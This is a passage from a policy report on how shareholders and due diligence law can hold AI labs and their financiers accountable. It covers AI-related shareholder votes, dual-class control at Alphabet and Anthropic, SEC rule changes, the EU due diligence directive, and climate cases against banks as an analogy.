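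Publishing principles is also a very low standard, because a company can promise to develop AI responsibly without saying what it tests for or what result would make it delay a product. The results of a human-rights impact assessment would give investors something to check, but Sustainable Investor reports that none of the major technology companies discloses them.

### What shareholders have voted on

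A shareholder proposal is a request that a company's owners vote on at its annual meeting. In the United States it is usually advisory, so the board can ignore it even if it passes. In most proposals on AI, shareholders ask the company for a report.

The table gives results from *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on voting, and from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. The earlier Microsoft and Apple results come from Open MIC's *Shareholders prepare to vote on handling of generative AI*, and Microsoft's 2025 result comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). A dash means these sources list no large supporter, though there may have been some.

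| Company and meeting | Request | Proponent | In favour | Large holders in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023–24 season | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Arjuna Capital | 21% | NBIM, New York City Comptroller, CalSTRS |
| Apple, 2024 | Report on AI, focused on risks to workers | AFL-CIO | 37.5% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether due diligence detects customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | Group of 60 shareholders | Over 26% | – |
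| Amazon, 2026 | Report on meeting climate goals despite AI's energy use | Shareholder coalition | 18.4% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Same | Trillium | 7.3% | – |
| Meta, 2026 | Same | Shareholder coalition | 6.9% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on oversight of data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | – |
| Meta, 2026 | Same | National Legal and Policy Center | 10.2% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity | 9.3% | – |
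| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on privacy and government use of cloud services | Zevin | 6.0% | NBIM |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | United Church of Canada's pension plan | 3.7% | – |

(The Alphabet figures count abstentions, which makes them slightly lower than Glass Lewis's.)

Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, even as the number of proposals reached double figures for the first time. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution.

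The proposals closest to the due diligence described earlier concern how governments use cloud services. In *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), a director at Zevin explains that investors want to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse. More than 40 investors with $1.15 trillion under management backed the request, but they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. NBIM also backed it, but its support did not change the outcome. At Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote, over 26% of votes favoured a similar request in 2025, and shareholders are due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

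None of the proposals in the table is about loss of control, biological weapons or any other catastrophe, and Glass Lewis's review mentions none that is. Some of the wording can mislead, because Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* describes proposals about misinformation, and an Alphabet proposal in the PRI's database uses the phrase "catastrophic scale" about disinformation. Someone may have filed a proposal on catastrophic risk that attracted little notice, but shareholders at these companies do not regularly vote on the subject. The request about Alphabet's audit committee concerned AI risks in general, so it could have covered catastrophic risk, but few shareholders supported it.

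### How founders' votes hide outside support

Some companies give their founders shares with extra votes, so the published result can greatly understate what other shareholders think. Suppose insiders hold 50.1% of the votes at a company and all vote against a proposal, which gets 12% overall. The entire 12% must have come from the other 49.9%, so outside support was 12 ÷ 49.9, or about 24%. In general:

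outside support = overall support ÷ (1 − insiders' share of the votes)

This assumes that everyone voted. If some outsiders did not vote, the insiders cast a larger share of the votes, and support among the outsiders who voted must have been higher than 24%.

Alphabet's Class B shares carry ten votes each. They make up 6.9% of its shares but 58.9% of its votes, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control more than half of all votes. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has 2.5%. At the 2026 meeting, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on the proposal about training data, 1.51 billion of them in favour. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes opposed it, support among the remaining votes was about 38%, compared with 12% overall.

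After the same correction, the climate proposals had similar support from outside investors at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, although Amazon's official result was more than twice as high as the other two. Amazon has only one class of shares, so its 18.4% needs no adjustment. At Alphabet, support without the Class B shares was an estimated 22.6%. Meta's founder controls 60.8% of the votes, so outside support there was at least 18%.

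Alphabet's AI proposals would all have failed even if the founders had not voted. The founders' votes did defeat a proposal to give every share one vote, which got 31% of the official vote and an estimated 96% of the votes from other shareholders. At Palantir, a data-analysis company, insiders may have blocked a human-rights impact assessment. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 56% of non-insider investors voted for it.

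### Anthropic's shareholders after the listing

The worked example fits Anthropic closely. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026) explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. A proposal the founders oppose can therefore get at most 49.9%. An official result of 12% would mean that about 24% of the other votes supported it. Our pension fund would have about 1% of the total vote if it held 2% of the other votes.

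At many companies, shareholders who lose a vote on a proposal can threaten to vote against the directors who ignored them. Anthropic's shareholders cannot remove a majority of the board that way, because that majority is elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure may make directors and managers hard to replace.

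Alphabet's founders would lose votes if they sold enough shares, but Anthropic's founders can give away most of their equity and keep their 50.1%. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

This arrangement could help or harm safety. Shareholders may want faster releases, as in the earlier example of a hedge fund that campaigns to move staff out of safety testing. Trustees with no shares and founders with a secure majority could refuse. But they could also ignore investors who wanted more testing, so the result depends on the judgement of a few people. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the power to pause a release would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Our pension fund could ask who has that power,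 whether they have ever used it, and whether their pay depends on sales.

### Changes to the US rules

Since 1942 a federal rule, now called Rule 14a-8, has required US companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the voting materials they send to all shareholders. Companies may leave out a proposal on certain grounds, and they used to ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, whether it would object. Fortune (2024) reported that the SEC refused to let Apple exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal on AI.

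In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop reviewing most of these requests for the coming season. Amazon's meetings show the effect. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with it on five, proponents withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

Shareholders across the market submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 the year before, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). The number that reached a vote also fell, from 627 in the 2023–24 season to 391 in 2024–25 and 334 in 2025–26, according to *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* by McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues.

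On 16 September 2026 the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed to abolish the rule. The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority, intrudes on state law and may have discouraged states from writing rules of their own. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine whether shareholders could make proposals. The SEC would also let management cast shareholders' votes on more of the proposals it had left out of its materials. Shareholders could opt out, but McRitchie (2026) points out in *Lobby Day* that those who did not respond would be treated as having consented.

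McRitchie, who opposes the change, says the SEC estimated savings of $39.6 million a year but put no dollar value on the benefits of shareholder proposals. This is a fair criticism of the SEC's accounting. He also cites a study that found a company's value rose 1.3% relative to the market when a corporate governance proposal passed, but that is weak evidence about AI proposals, which have not come close to passing.

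The public comment period closed on 20 November, and the SEC could take its final vote before the 2027 meetings. Webb and Gambetta (2026) report in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that a lawsuit could delay the change, and that some investors fear a "race to bottom" in which states compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights. Companies could keep the old system voluntarily. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to make proposals through 2027, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

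Anthropic's new shareholders may never get to use the federal rule on shareholder proposals. It requires them to have owned their shares for at least a year, so someone who bought in the November 2026 offering could not file a proposal until late 2027, and the rule may be gone by then.

### Have the proposals achieved anything?

The companies usually reply that they already do what shareholders propose. Alphabet told shareholders in 2026 that its frameworks provided comprehensive oversight of training data, that its AI principles already reduced the risk of misinformation, and that it published enough about its climate plans. In 2024 Meta opposed a proposal on misinformation by pointing to its responsible AI principles, its board's oversight and its spending on the problem. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Amazon and Meta also said their climate disclosures were sufficient.

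These answers are sometimes reasonable, because another report may add little to those a company already publishes. But a company that says its safeguards work is assessing itself, and the proposals mostly ask for more of these self-assessments. The Deccan Herald column *Alphabet's AI critics are asking the wrong questions* objects that the reports would come from Alphabet and not from independent researchers or regulators, and calls the proposals closer to "performative activism" than to an effort at meaningful change. This is a good objection, but proponents could meet it by asking for an independent assessment, as NBIM's expectations already do.

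Investors' clearest successes came without a vote. The AFL-CIO withdrew proposals at Disney and Comcast after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shareholders push for big tech to report on human rights risks*. Both companies had something to gain by avoiding a public vote. Without Rule 14a-8, investors would find it harder to bargain this way, because a company that could leave a proposal off the ballot would have less reason to negotiate.

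Alphabet's new risk committee is more doubtful evidence that investors succeeded. The company created the committee in October 2025, then cited it as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee. Investors' interest in board oversight may have encouraged Alphabet to create it, but the timing alone does not prove this, and the committee met only once that year. At Microsoft, the summary of the Israeli surveillance review appeared about six months after the 2025 vote, but journalists, employees and campaigners had also been pressing the company. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the summary does not explain the review's methods or mention remedy.

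A proposal on catastrophic risk would probably need to be more specific than most of those in the table. Our pension fund could ask Alphabet to have an independent evaluator check, before each major release, whether the model can help users make a pathogen, and to publish the main conclusions. This would address a specific danger without telling the board how to organise itself. The founders could still vote it down. But if it won a third of the outside votes, the board would know that the concern went well beyond a few activists, and the fund would have allies for its next meeting with the company.

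## Which due diligence laws cover finance and the use of products?

A company's board can usually refuse a shareholder proposal to examine the labs the company finances or supplies, but a law can require the company to examine them. The European Union and several European countries have made human-rights due diligence compulsory for large companies, but these laws mostly concern the companies' suppliers. None of them clearly requires a bank to examine a lab before lending to it. The French law is the only one under which a court has ruled that a company must consider what customers do with its products, and the company has appealed.

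### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), better known as the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, requires member states to pass national laws implementing it. Its approach is similar to that of the voluntary UN and OECD standards. A company must identify its actual and potential adverse impacts, prevent or mitigate them, consult the people affected, run a complaints procedure and report publicly. National authorities can investigate companies and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

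The directive covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover of more than €1.5 billion. It also covers non-EU companies, such as American chipmakers and cloud providers, if their turnover within the EU is more than €1.5 billion, regardless of how many people they employ. The directive applies only if a company meets these thresholds for two years in a row.

The directive uses other names for the three tiers of involvement. A company can cause an impact alone, cause it jointly with a business partner, or have a partner that causes it alone. A recital (a numbered paragraph of the preamble) in the original 2024 text, published by the Council of the EU, explains that "jointly causing" corresponds to contributing and includes substantially facilitating or incentivising a partner's harm. Only companies that cause an impact, alone or jointly, must provide remediation.

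A careless loan to a lab might seem to fit this description. But the directive covers far fewer business relationships than the UN Guiding Principles, which include the whole value chain. Apart from its own operations and its subsidiaries, a company has to examine only the partners in its *chain of activities*, which has two parts:

- **Upstream:** partners whose work goes into the company's goods or services, for example by designing, mining, manufacturing, transporting or developing something for them.
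- **Downstream:** partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf.

A seller does not have to examine how customers use its product, because using a product is not distributing it for the seller. The downstream duties also cover only products, so a company that sells services has no duties concerning its customers.

A further exemption applies to products covered by the EU's rules on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) or by export controls on weapons. Once the authorities have approved the export, the seller no longer has to examine the product's distribution, transport and storage. According to the 2024 recitals, the dual-use rules already direct governments to consider whether a buyer might use the goods for internal repression or serious violations of human rights.

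Banks, insurers, pension institutions and fund managers count as companies under the directive, although investment funds do not. But a recital places the clients who receive a financial company's services outside its chain of activities. Travers Smith's *The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* concludes that a bank need not do due diligence on its borrowers, and that an asset manager generally has no duties concerning the companies in its funds.

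A third recital says that financial companies are nevertheless "expected" to consider adverse impacts and use their leverage, including their shareholder rights. According to Hogan Lovells' *European due diligence financial players are not fully excluded*, this was a compromise, because member states had opposed covering the clients of financial companies. Courts can use a recital to interpret a law, but a recital does not create a duty by itself, so a bank that ignored this one would probably not break any rule.

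The outcome for banks is close to what the Thun Group argued for in 2017. OHCHR replied then that a decision to lend is one of the bank's own activities. A critic could still argue this, but it is much harder to do so under the directive because it expressly leaves out banks' clients.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The EU narrowed the directive before any company had to comply with it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), adopted in February, raised the thresholds from 1,000 employees and €450 million to their present level. This may have cut the number of companies covered by about 70%, according to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I*. The official aims were to reduce the burden on business and focus on the largest companies, which have the most influence over their value chains.

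Member states now have until July 2028 to pass their national laws, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029. After that, a company has to reassess its due diligence at least every five years, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe new risks have arisen. The requirement to reassess when new risks arise will matter more for anyone doing business with a frontier lab, because a lab can release several generations of models in five years.

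The amendment also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability. National law now determines whether victims can sue a company for poor due diligence. If the company is liable under that law, victims have a right to full compensation. Member states no longer have to apply their own liability rules to harm that happens abroad. This could matter after a pandemic, because European courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage occurred.

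Victims can still win damages under national law, but the sums may be small. In March 2026 a French court awarded the first damages under France's due diligence law (Clifford Chance, *French court awards first ever damages under the French duty of vigilance*, 2026). Eighty former employees each sought €70,000, and the court awarded six of them €8,000 each. It also held that the law can apply to harm suffered outside France.

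The amendment's most important change for financiers was to drop the requirement that the European Commission report by July 2026 on whether to add due diligence duties for financial services and investment. The reason given was that the deadline left too little time to learn from the new framework, which justifies postponing the review but is a poor reason to abolish it.

By July 2031 the Commission must report on how the directive is working and assess whether to revise the definition of "chain of activities". It could then reconsider both finance and the use of products, although it does not have to propose a change. Clifford Chance therefore goes too far in concluding that the amendment removed any possibility of reviewing the treatment of finance.

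Member states can also act earlier by passing stricter due diligence rules for specific products, services or situations, but not for an entire sector. The amendment's recitals justify this freedom partly by the need to deal with "emerging specific risks". A national law on computing contracts for training frontier models might therefore be allowed, but a general duty for all banks to examine their borrowers probably would not.

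### How do the French, German and Norwegian laws compare?

France passed its duty of vigilance law in 2017. Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act and Norway's Transparency Act followed in 2021. The table compares them with the EU directive.

| Law | Does it reach a bank's clients? | Does it reach what customers do with a product? |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | No | No |
| French duty of vigilance law | Unsettled | Yes for an oil company, according to a 2026 judgment under appeal |
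| German Supply Chain Due Diligence Act | Probably not | No |
| Norwegian Transparency Act | Probably not | No |

The French law applies to companies with headquarters in France and at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, as Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) explains. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm from their own activities, their subsidiaries, and the subcontractors and suppliers with whom they have an established relationship. Customers are not on this list, but in June 2026 a Paris court ordered the oil company TotalEnergies to include in its plan the emissions that customers produce when they burn its fuel. The court treated those emissions as a result of the company's own activities because they have an established causal link to its fuel production and the company can influence them.

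Verfassungsblog's *Corporate Duty of Vigilance in Climate Litigation* (2026) reads the judgment as extending the duty to foreseeable risks that are economically and causally linked to a company's business model, even if others produce the emissions. A similar argument could apply to banks, whose business model is lending. No court has decided whether the French law reaches that far, though a case against BNP Paribas is pending, according to Simmons & Simmons' *French Duty of Vigilance*.

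The German law is clearer on the use of products. It defines a supply chain as running from the extraction of raw materials to delivery to the end customer, so what happens after delivery falls outside it. A bank's duties probably do not extend to its borrowers, because a borrower is normally a customer and not a supplier.

Norway's law uses the OECD's three tiers, but it limits the relevant relationships to the supply chain and to other businesses that provide the company with goods or services. This leaves out people who buy the company's products and seems to leave out most borrowers.

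France and Germany may yet narrow their laws. The amended directive allows member states to adjust existing due diligence laws, particularly their scope, to align them with it.

### What would a lab's backers have to check?

Suppose it is 2030 and our lab's backers operate under national laws that closely follow the directive. Each backer is large enough for those laws to apply, except where noted.

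The bank is about to lend the lab $4 billion. The bank must examine how it treats its own staff, what its subsidiaries do, and where it gets its computers and office services, but it does not have to examine the lab. If it also buys the lab's model to answer customers' questions, perhaps for a few million dollars a year, the lab becomes one of its suppliers, and the bank has to consider the risks in how the lab develops that product.

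The exemption for funds covers venture funds. A venture fund's manager can count as a company but will almost never be big enough to be covered. At the typical fee of 2% a year, a manager would need about €75 billion under management to earn €1.5 billion in fees. Even then, it would generally have no duties concerning the labs in its portfolio.

An asset manager might have due diligence duties concerning its own investors. Savourey and Litwin (2024), in *The Financial Sector and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD)*, ask whether the institutions that provide its money count as upstream, since the manager could not operate without them. If they do, the manager would have to examine a sovereign wealth fund that invests with it, but not the lab that receives the money.

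The chipmaker has the most due diligence to do, almost all of it upstream. It must look into the mines, smelters and factories behind its processors, and into any distributor that stores or ships them on its behalf. It does not have to examine what the lab trains on them. Export controls make little difference, because the directive would not cover the lab's use of the processors anyway. They only exempt the chipmaker from checking how approved exports are shipped, and a processor controlled only by American law would not qualify for that exemption.

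Campaigners could try to use the TotalEnergies argument against the chipmaker, since Debevoise expects the judgment to influence how courts interpret the directive. They would have to show that the foreseeable use of a processor is part of the chipmaker's own operations. The comparison with oil is weak because nearly all fuel is burned, while very few processors will ever be used to help make a pathogen.

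The cloud provider's duties depend on what it sells. If it only rents processors to the lab, it has no downstream duties because it is selling a service, but it must still examine its data centres and the companies that build and equip them. If it also offers the lab's model to its own customers, the lab becomes an upstream partner because it helps develop the provider's service. The provider would then have to assess the risks in how the lab develops and tests that model, and seek contractual assurances from the lab if it found serious risks.

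As a last resort, the provider would have to stop extending the relationship and, if the law governing the contract allows it, suspend the activities concerned. The 2024 text would have required it to end the relationship in severe cases where it saw no reasonable prospect of success, but the amendment removed that duty. If national law made the provider liable for damage it caused jointly with the lab, victims might be able to recover the whole amount from either company. OHCHR, by contrast, would ask each contributor to pay only its own share.

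Our lab would also fall under the directive if it had enough turnover in the EU. It would then have to examine its own operations. The right to life is the first right on the directive's list, so neglecting safeguards against a deadly pathogen could count as a potential adverse impact. The lab would also have to examine its suppliers, including the cloud provider and the chipmaker, and how its processors were made. The chipmaker would have no duty to examine what the lab was making with those processors.

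Frontier AI safety laws in the EU, California and New York place their duties on developers, not on the developers' financiers.

### Are there good reasons to leave out finance?

Savourey and Litwin report that supporters of the exclusion worried about the regulatory burden and thought financial companies were too far removed from the harm their clients do. A large bank may lend to thousands of small firms, and a duty to examine all of them could produce a lot of paperwork but little protection. A possible fine of up to 3% of turnover would encourage the bank to document everything.

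Distance is a weaker argument for excusing banks, because the directive already requires companies to investigate distant suppliers. A manufacturer may never have heard of the mine that produced its cobalt, whereas a bank has usually met its borrower, studied its accounts and signed a contract with it. If limited visibility does not excuse the manufacturer, it is hard to see why it should excuse the bank. The directive also lets both limit the cost of due diligence by starting with a broad survey based on information they can reasonably obtain, then investigating only the areas where harm is most likely and most severe.

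Supporters can also point to the EU's Taxonomy Regulation, under which an activity counts as environmentally sustainable only if it meets minimum safeguards based on the UN and OECD standards. The EU's fund disclosure rules take a similar approach to funds with a sustainability objective. Savourey and Litwin argue that meeting the minimum safeguards may involve due diligence on the whole value chain, including clients.

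These rules would apply to a fund that advertised its stake in our lab as sustainable, but not to an ordinary technology fund or a bank that made no such claim. Large banks may also have to report on their clients under the EU's separate sustainability reporting rules, which are not limited to suppliers. But a bank could comply by publishing what it knows about a risk without doing anything to reduce it.

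The main argument for including finance is that lenders and investors decide which projects get money. Baker McKenzie's *European Union* says financial institutions can help bring about change this way. It predicted that they would find it hard to escape the directive entirely, partly because they would still have to adopt plans for the transition to a low-carbon economy, but the 2026 amendment abolished that duty.

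A legal duty could also help banks that want to be careful, like the one in the Thun Group's example that lost a client by asking about forced labour. If every large bank had to ask, a client would gain much less by switching. But a lab could still turn to a private credit fund, which the directive exempts, or to a foreign bank with little business in Europe.

### Are there good reasons to leave out the use of products?

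Sellers have a better case for exemption than lenders, because they often don't know how a product is used after they sell it. A duty to prevent every misuse of a kitchen knife or a laptop would be absurd. Governments already license the export of some dangerous goods and have intelligence about buyers that private companies lack.

But the exclusion also covers products whose main danger lies in their use. A critic quoted in City AM's *Why Financial Institutions Cannot Ignore the CSDDD* gave the example of bullets. Under the draft law, the manufacturer would have had to assess the risks of storing and transporting them "but not their actual use". For controlled weapons, the final text also ends the duty to check storage and transport once the export is approved.

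An export licence is a poor substitute for due diligence on a lab, because export controls do not require permitted buyers to test their models. Our lab's processors may also never cross a border where a licence is required.

Legislators could limit a duty for sellers to contracts for enough computing power to train a frontier model, and require the seller to ask for an independent assessment of the lab's safeguards. There are few such contracts, so the cost would be modest. The same law could apply a similar rule to very large loans to the labs. The amended directive seems to let a member state try this. But a lab that disliked one country's rules could borrow money and rent processors in another, so the duty would work much better if the EU or the United States adopted it.

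## What do climate cases show about responsibility for a global risk?

Climate change is the closest tested comparison to catastrophic AI risk. It threatens people in every country, no single company causes it, and many banks and investors finance the companies that contribute to it. Since 2017, campaigners have asked complaints offices, courts and UN experts what oil companies and their financiers owe the people at risk. Most disputes about banks concern *financed emissions*, the share of its clients' greenhouse gas emissions that a bank counts as its own.

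### How to calculate a bank's share of emissions

A common method comes from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, a financial industry group. For each client, a bank makes this calculation:

financed emissions = (the bank's finance ÷ the company's value) × the company's emissions

The company's value is the combined value of its shares and debt. A bank with $2 billion in a company valued at $100 billion has a share of 2%. If the company emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the bank's financed emissions from that client are 1 million tonnes. The bank repeats this for its other clients and adds up the results.

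The total can change for reasons unrelated to the climate. If the company's value doubles to $200 billion, the bank's share falls to 1% and its financed emissions halve, even though the company pollutes as much as before. If the bank sells the loan to another bank, the million tonnes move to the buyer's accounts.

The total also depends on which emissions the bank counts. Scope 1 emissions come from a company's own operations and scope 2 from the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, including the fuel its customers burn. An oil company's scope 3 emissions can be an airline's scope 1 emissions, so a bank that finances both may count the same tonne twice.

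An absolute target limits total emissions, while an intensity target limits emissions per unit of product. If a bank's steelmaking clients cut their emissions per tonne of steel by 10% but make 20% more steel, they meet a 10% intensity target while their total emissions rise by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08).

### The 2017 complaint against ING

In May 2017 Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace, BankTrack and Milieudefensie (Friends of the Earth Netherlands) complained to the Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) about ING, the largest Dutch bank. ING published the emissions from its own operations but not those it financed, and it had no target for reducing its financed emissions. The groups wanted it to publish them and set a target by 2018. ING called the complaint impracticable, unnecessary and unfounded, according to OECD Watch, but agreed to mediation.

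In its final statement of April 2019, the Netherlands National Contact Point (NCP) wrote that the OECD Guidelines demand that commercial banks "put effort into defining, where appropriate, concrete targets" for their impact (quoted in the NCP's *Evaluation of the NCP Final Statement*, 2020). These targets should move towards alignment with national policies and international commitments, especially the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Oxfam Novib took this to mean that banks must set such targets, which is stronger than what the NCP wrote. The NCP did not establish whether ING had breached the Guidelines (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*).

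ING committed to reduce its exposure to thermal coal to nearly zero by 2025 and to finance no new coal-fired power plants. It had also begun to measure the climate impact of its loans sector by sector. The NCP accepted that a bank finds financed emissions harder to measure and control than its own, but encouraged ING to set intermediate targets.

When the NCP followed up in November 2020, ING had published two progress reports and planned to cut its finance for oil and gas production by 19% by 2040. The groups welcomed this but pointed out that most of ING's loans to energy companies still went to fossil fuels. The procedure ended there, and Milieudefensie later took ING to court.

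### Milieudefensie's case against Shell

Milieudefensie had already sued Shell, and in May 2021 The Hague District Court (2021) ordered the company to cut its group's carbon dioxide emissions by a net 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. No statute contained this figure. The judges derived Shell's obligation from the general duty of care in Dutch tort law, the law on civil wrongs. In a journal note on the case, Macchi and van Zeben explain that the judges relied extensively on non-binding international standards, including the UN Guiding Principles, to interpret that duty.

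The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to reduce its emissions. Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*, a law firm's analysis, traces this duty to an unwritten standard of care and to human rights. But the judges could not determine what percentage reduction applied to Shell. They also doubted that an order to reduce its scope 3 emissions, which make up around 90% of its total, would work, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling other producers' fuel and another company would take over the trade.

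Milieudefensie argues that a duty without a target is too weak (Insurance Journal, *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions*, 2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard its appeal on 22 May 2026 and will decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons. Shell (2026) maintains that it did. In its legal guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), Chambers expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has started a second case over Shell's plans to produce more natural gas without reducing its oil production (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Netherlands*, 2026).

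In May 2026, however, Germany's highest civil court rejected climate cases against BMW and Mercedes-Benz, and did not accept that it had a role in deciding how far companies must cut emissions. Chambers describes these as the first final judgments on the question from a European country's top civil court. If the Dutch Supreme Court agrees with the German judges, even the general duty that the Dutch appeal court recognised could be in doubt.

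### The lawsuits against ING and BNP Paribas

Milieudefensie sued ING in March 2025. In a summary of its claim, Milieudefensie puts ING's emissions for 2024 at 262 million tonnes, using the bank's own figure. This is more than one and a half times the emissions of the whole of the Netherlands, and nearly all of it comes from ING's clients. The group wants the court to order ING to:

- halve its total emissions by 2030 and keep reducing them afterwards
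- reduce emissions in eight polluting sectors it finances, such as steel and aviation
- stop financing companies that develop new oil and gas projects
- ask all its large corporate clients for a good climate plan.

Milieudefensie bases its case against ING on a Dutch rule against causing a great danger when measures to prevent it are available. It has to show, among other things, that the danger is sufficiently great, that ING could have acted differently, and that ING was aware of it. Milieudefensie says ING has known since 2007 how serious climate change is.

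ING's *Climate case*, the bank's own account, gives three main replies. The first is that other banks would finance the clients ING dropped, so dropping them might make its loan book look greener but would not reduce global emissions. The second is that Dutch and EU climate laws deliberately do not require banks to withdraw from high-emission industries. The third is that companies need finance to become cleaner, and ING can't provide it if it has to drop them.

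Milieudefensie answers ING's first reply by listing climate and other cases in which high courts rejected similar arguments. But the defendants in those cases were governments. When a government cuts its country's emissions, no other government emits more to replace them, whereas a borrower refused by one bank can go to another. The appeal court's reasoning about Shell's fuel trade applies more closely to ING, and it favours ING. ING's third reply is strong for a steelmaker that needs a loan for a cleaner furnace, but weak for an oil company that borrows to open a new field.

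On 9 September 2026 the Amsterdam District Court ruled all the claims admissible, so it will consider them in full. Milieudefensie (2026) expects hearings in spring 2027, ten years after the complaint to the NCP.

Three groups sued BNP Paribas in February 2023 under France's duty of vigilance law. They want the bank to stop financing fossil fuels and described the case as a world first, according to ThePrint. The Climate Litigation Database's *Notre Affaire à Tous, Les Amis de la Terre, and Oxfam France* reports that they also rely on French rules about ecological damage. No court had ruled on the substance of the case by late 2026.

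The June 2026 judgment against TotalEnergies, under the same law, gives those groups only limited help. The court accepted that the duty of vigilance covers climate change, but did not order the cuts the claimants had requested, which were 37% in oil production and 25% in gas production by 2030. Quell and Corbet (2026) report in *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months* that the court gave the company six months to improve its plan and scheduled a hearing for January. The judges said that under the law companies are not responsible for climate change as a whole, but are expected to act "according to their own situation". A bank's situation presumably includes what it lends and to whom, though the judges did not need to decide this.

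### The UN experts' letters about Saudi Aramco

In September 2021 ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, complained to UN human rights experts about Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, and its financiers. In June 2023 five sets of experts, including the UN working group on business and human rights, wrote to Aramco and Saudi Arabia. They also wrote to four other governments and about a dozen financial institutions, including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which all later worked on Anthropic's share offering (Climate Litigation Database).

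UN experts had received allegations that Aramco was maintaining oil production, exploring for more oil and gas, and misrepresenting information. Al-Monitor's *UN experts challenge Saudi Aramco over climate change* (2023) quotes them as saying that such activities harm the right to "a clean, healthy and sustainable environment". They published their letters two months after sending them.

Such letters set out allegations and ask the recipients to respond. The experts cannot order a bank to do anything, and they did not decide whether these banks had contributed to harm or were only linked to it. After the banks replied, ClientEarth wrote to ten of them about their responsibilities towards clients in the energy sector. The main result so far is a public record of what the experts told each bank about its client, which will make it harder for a bank to claim credibly that it was unaware of the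 human-rights concerns.

This procedure would be fairly easy to use for AI. A campaign group could complain to the same working group about a lab and its lenders without first finding a court with jurisdiction or calculating each lender's share of the risk.

### The International Court of Justice's opinion

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. It also asked what legal consequences follow if states fail to do this and cause harm, including to future generations. The court's advisory opinion, delivered on 23 July 2025, is not binding but carries considerable authority.

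The ICJ found that states have legal obligations to protect the climate. ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* explains that a state can breach these obligations by failing to limit what private companies emit. The court also found that scientists can determine each state's total contribution to climate change, and that an injured state can hold one responsible state to account even if others share the blame. It rejected some governments' argument that nobody could separate one country's contribution from everyone else's (Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*).

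Compensation is harder to obtain because a claimant has to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. The ICJ judges neither presumed this link nor accepted that climate change is too diffuse for anyone to prove it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Defining state obligations in a warming world*. In a separate declaration, Judge Nolte cautioned that science can measure a state's emissions but cannot determine how far they were wrongful (Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations*).

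The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change concerns states, so it gives no one a direct claim against a bank. But Savaresi and McVey (2025), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, think it could have far-reaching consequences for how private emitters are regulated, because governments now have a stronger legal reason to act. Governments were still working out those consequences in late 2026. In November, the Dutch government wrote to parliament about what the opinion means for the Netherlands (*Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering*, 2026).

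### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

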